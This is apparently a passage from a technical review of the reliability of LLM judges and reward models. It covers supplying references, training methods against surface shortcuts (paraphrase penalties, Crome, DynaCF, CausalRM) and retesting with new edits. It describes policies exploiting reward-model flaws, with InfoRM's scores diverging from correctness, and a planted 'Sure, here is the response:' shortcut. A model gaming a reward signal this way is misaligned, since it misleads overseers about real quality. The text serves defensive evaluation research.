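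One promising approach is to have the judge classify the error and use a fixed table to assign the score. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) used judges to choose between competing rules in 48 comparisons. When the judges scored answers on a five-point scale, their systematic errors worked against the human result in 29 comparisons for DeepSeek and 21 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. When the judges only classified errors and the table assigned the scores, this happened in four comparisons for each judge.

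General advice to be careful seems to help much less. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models grade 224 handwritten answers from high-school mathematics exams, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the answers. A second human grader re-marked 50 of the answers and never differed from the expert by that much.

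In 26 of its 64 large errors, Gemini misjudged the severity of a mistake. Typically, it gave partial credit for work that followed a miscalculation when the marking scheme allowed none. These errors resemble the insurer's nine cases, but better instructions didn't help here. The share of large errors was 34.8% with an added verification step and 31.2% with several judges voting. Verification appeared to add about 14 large errors, which could be chance, but there is no sign that it helped. Even with two marked examples from the same problem, Gemini matched the expert exactly on less than 40% of answers.

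Instructions may be more useful for preventing false alarms. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, telling the judge what the answer had to do reduced false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other input they tried. In another, numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint lowered the number of false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88.

### References and sources

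The evidence for supplying information is stronger. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims to check against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents, barely above the chance level of 0.5, and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The best judge without the documents did much worse than the worst judge with them, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

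The judge may not need much of the source. In another experiment, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the text kept 98% of the recall it had with the full text. The insurer should therefore be able to supply just one page of the policy, as long as it can reliably find the right page.

A reference answer is a less dependable substitute. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that references raised average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%, and that smaller models benefited more. But judges given the same reference will also share its mistakes, so higher agreement doesn't by itself mean better judgements.

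References help most when a question has only one right answer. For news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. The judge presumably treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

Incomplete references cause a similar problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examined 26 answers that people judged correct but that were marked wrong based on the references. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Answers that matched the reference were nearly always correct, so the judge needs other evidence mainly when there is no match.

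The judge also has to use what it receives. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges often ignored the reference and relied on what they had learned in training. Common prompt changes didn't fix this. A judge that does this could also ignore the insurer's policy page where it differs from the policies the judge learned about in training. The insurer can test for this by changing a figure in the policy page and checking that the scores change accordingly.

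Asking the judge to write its own reference wouldn't help the insurer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this improves the verdict when the judge's own answer is right but worsens it when the answer is wrong.

Leaving out the source does more damage when another model acts on the judge's feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its responses to prompts with explicit constraints, such as a required format. It met 84% of the constraints at first and 70% after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task. When the model was told to revise but given no feedback, it met 87%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did nearly as much harm.

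### Penalising score differences between paraphrases

A standard reward model takes no grading instructions or reference, so repairing one usually means changing its training. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If s is the score in the training data, r(y) the model's score for the answer and r(y′) its score for the paraphrase, training minimises the average of

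[r(y) − s]² + α × [r(y) − r(y′)]²

The first term penalises wrong scores and the second penalises differences between the two versions. The second term alone would be useless, since a model could reduce it to zero by giving every text a 7. The researchers weighted the second term heavily, setting α to 10. Suppose the right score is 4. A model that gives the original answer 4.0 and the paraphrase 3.5 has a loss of 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. A model that gives both 3.7 has a loss of 0.09, although it scores the original less accurately.

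They trained on HelpSteer2, a set of rated conversations, with paraphrases generated by Llama 3 70B. The table compares the resulting model with one trained the ordinary way on the four parts of RewardBench, before and after reWordBench's edits.

| Part | Unedited: ordinary → penalised | Edited: ordinary → penalised | Drop: ordinary → penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
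| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, where the responses differ more subtly, the drop in accuracy from unedited to edited pairs shrank by about half. But more than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on unedited pairs, and the rest came from a 3.6-point rise on edited pairs. On Safety, the penalised model had a smaller drop but was less accurate both before and after the edits, so a tester who reported only the drop would count it as a success.

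Training with a penalty on paraphrases helped with quite different edits. On Chat Hard, the average drop caused by all the other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. The drop caused by paraphrasing hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4, possibly because the paraphraser sometimes erased the subtle difference between the two responses, which no training could repair.

Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the penalty, reduced the Chat Hard drop to 12.9 points, so the extra data explains only part of the gain.

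The researchers also used both reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, and to fine-tune a language model on those chosen. Results with the penalised model won up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B judged the comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so an unrelated judge or human readers would have provided better evidence.

### Training on damaging and neutral edits

A penalty on paraphrases teaches a reward model when to hold its score, but not when to lower it. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train for both with a method called Crome:

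1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities worse or better. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The method takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so the reward model learns to score them equally.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

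A training example might pair a question about income tax with two answers about exercise, one long and one short. This teaches the reward model not to reward length when neither answer is relevant. It also encourages the model to use the question, which some of the mathematical reward models in Xu and colleagues' study seemed to neglect.

For the damaging and improving edits, Crome uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a neutral pair with a gap of Δ between the scores, it adds

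−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability for that gap. This penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to 1.55 when they are three points apart.

This set includes rewrites that improve the answer as well as rewrites that damage it, so a reward model can't identify the better answer merely by recognising rewritten text. The rewriting model's style is therefore less likely to become a shortcut than in a set of only damaging edits.

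Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with *RRM*'s method, which adds comparisons with answers to other questions. These are the RewardBench results for scalar reward models based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| *RRM* | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

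The pattern was similar in six combinations of base model and training format. Crome beat ordinary training on Safety by 8 to 15 points every time, but scored 0.3 to 1.5 points lower on Chat. It also did worse than RRM on Chat Hard in three of the six.

On a reconstruction of reWordBench, a Gemma 2 9B model that was trained with Crome and compared two answers directly beat the baselines on 21 of 23 edits. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% between RewardBench and the edited version, compared with 21.5% for *RRM*. It was only slightly less sensitive to the edits than *RRM*, so most of its advantage comes from being more accurate in general.

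The best kind of neutral pair depended on the benchmark. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content and labeling the two a tie worked best. Adding any kind of neutral pair worked better than training on damaging and improving edits alone.

Crome also did well at choosing among several responses. With four candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 14%. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. In both cases, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties.

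### Giving less weight to sensitive examples

*DynaCF* uses surface edits to decide how much the reward model should learn from each training pair. Before training, a script edits each preferred response in several ways. During training, the method repeatedly recalculates the margin of each edited version over the rejected response. The sensitivity s of the pair is

s = average size of the margin change + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference

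where μ is a constant. The pair's weight in training is then

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose a pair has a margin of 1.2, and two edits change it to 1.1 and 0.9. The average change is 0.2 and the preference never reverses, so the weight is 0.8. Another pair has a margin of 0.5, which the edits change to 0.1 and −0.3. The average change is 0.6, and half the edits reverse the preference. If μ is 0.4, then s = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the weight is 0.2.

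On the hard comparisons in *RM-Bench*, where style favours the worse response, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model based on Qwen3 4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3 8B. Accuracy hardly changed on the easy comparisons, where style favours the better response. The smaller model still scored 91.1% on these, so most of its style bias remains.

The sensitivity has to be recalculated during training, because an untrained reward model hasn't yet acquired the shortcuts that the edits are supposed to reveal. When the researchers calculated it only once, before training, accuracy on the hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, which is worse than with no weighting. Recalculating it throughout training added about 12% to 13% overhead.

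Training directly on the edited pairs as well made the results worse. The stronger version of this extra training lowered overall accuracy on *RM-Bench* from 73.1% to 71.8%. The quality of the edits may be one reason, since ordinary chat edits need to share only 55% of their words with the original to pass the validity check. If an edit removes something useful, the margin should shrink, and the method will then give less weight to a good example.

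### Separating reasons from shortcuts inside the model

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the reward model's structure and don't need edited pairs at all. A normal reward model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the score from that. Their version, CausalRM, splits the embedding into two parts. One is meant to hold the causes of people's preferences, and the other is meant to hold everything else, such as length. It works as follows:

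1. The model calculates the score from the causal part only. A penalty discourages this part from keeping more information than it needs.
2. An additional component, the adversary, tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal part.
3. As the adversary's training signal passes back to the rest of the model, its sign is reversed. The adversary gets better at predicting, while the model learns to remove whatever made the prediction possible.
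4. Another component reconstructs the original embedding from both parts, so the model can't simply throw information away.

This reasoning may fail if raters usually chose longer answers, because length then predicts their choices just as a real reason would. The adversary would push information about length out of the non-causal part, possibly into the causal part. Ordinary preference data doesn't mark length as a shortcut, so the method relies heavily on the penalty in step 1 to keep that information out of the causal part.

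The results are better than this argument suggests. The researchers planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. Accuracy on the main dialogue test fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model but only 1.7 for CausalRM. It fell by 4.0 for InfoRM, an earlier method that has a similar penalty but doesn't split the embedding.

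Without a planted shortcut, CausalRM's accuracy gains over ordinary training were modest, at 2.2 points on the main mathematics tests and 1.7 on the main dialogue tests. CausalRM did worse on some individual test sets, including MATH, a collection of competition problems (58.4% compared with 60.2%). The gains were larger in reinforcement learning, where language models trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the main mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained with an ordinary reward model.

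The evidence about length is weaker. CausalRM's average score barely varied between short and long solutions, but these were different solutions to different problems. Lengthening and shortening the same solution would have tested the effect of length directly.

### Retesting with new kinds of edit

A repair can fix the failures in a test without fixing their cause, so the retest needs edits that weren't used in the repair. Suppose the insurer adds the policy page and a table of deductions to its judge's prompt, and the judge now catches 84 of the 90 false figures, or 93%. The tester then has a different language model make 100 new edits to previously unused answers.

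| New edit | Detected |
|---|---|
| False condition, such as who the policy covers | 36 of 40 |
| Reversed statement | 27 of 30 |
| Exclusion left out | 11 of 30 |

The repair also helps the judge detect other false statements, but not missing statements, and the old test could not have shown this limit. The tester should also repeat the surface edits, because a judge with stricter instructions may have started marking down harmless changes.

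This separation matters even more for trained evaluators, because they can learn to recognise a kind of edit or the style of the model that wrote it. If one language model writes all the damaged answers in both training and testing, a reward model could do well by detecting that language model's prose. Keeping some texts out of training doesn't prevent this, so the tester has to hold back whole edit types and use a different generator for the test.

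The published repairs meet this standard to different degrees. Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, so their result on many other edits is persuasive. Their result on paraphrases is less persuasive because the same model wrote the paraphrases for training and testing. Srivastava and colleagues never trained Crome on reWordBench's edits. When they repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 27B instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter, Crome still beat the baselines on 18 of 23 edits. *DynaCF* targets length and formatting, the same features that vary in *RM-Bench*, so its gains there provide little evidence about other shortcuts.

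*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a repair that needs no retraining and works on edits that weren't used to calibrate it. Those edits may still resemble the ones that were, and the paper leaves entirely new families of edit for future work.

### What a passed test can't rule out

Some evidence suggests that results on edits carry over to other settings. SANE's ranking of judges matched one based on human labels, and *Reward Auditor*'s test predicted which reward models noisy training would harm most. But a test can only include edits that somebody thought of, and real errors may differ from them.

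Mao and colleagues had four judges grade the students' exam answers and solutions that language models wrote while imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off on 28.7% of the real answers but only 12.8% of the imitations. All four judges did better on the imitations, though DeepSeek-V3.2 only slightly. Some of the gap could come from the two sets having different mixes of good and bad solutions. Still, a judge that detects errors planted by a language model may do considerably worse on errors made by people.

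Optimisation makes a reward model's rare failures more common because it favours whatever scores well. If a reward model passes all 300 tests on randomly chosen responses, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 responses would select a failure 47% of the time if failures always earned the top score. Reinforcement learning can also produce text unlike anything in the original sample.

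Yang and colleagues' results for InfoRM show that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test may reveal little about how well it works in training. On mathematics problems from outside its training data, InfoRM picked the better solution 82.5% of the time, almost the same as an ordinary reward model's 83.0%. The language model trained with the ordinary reward model then solved 83.1% of such problems, while the one trained with InfoRM solved 49.9%, down from 80.0% before the training. During training, InfoRM's scores diverged sharply from the share of correct answers. Poor tuning may have contributed to the drop, but nothing in the accuracy results suggested it would be so large.

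Developers can watch for this by regularly checking the highest-scoring outputs against correct answers or having people read them. When they find a new flaw, they can turn it into an edit and add it to the test.
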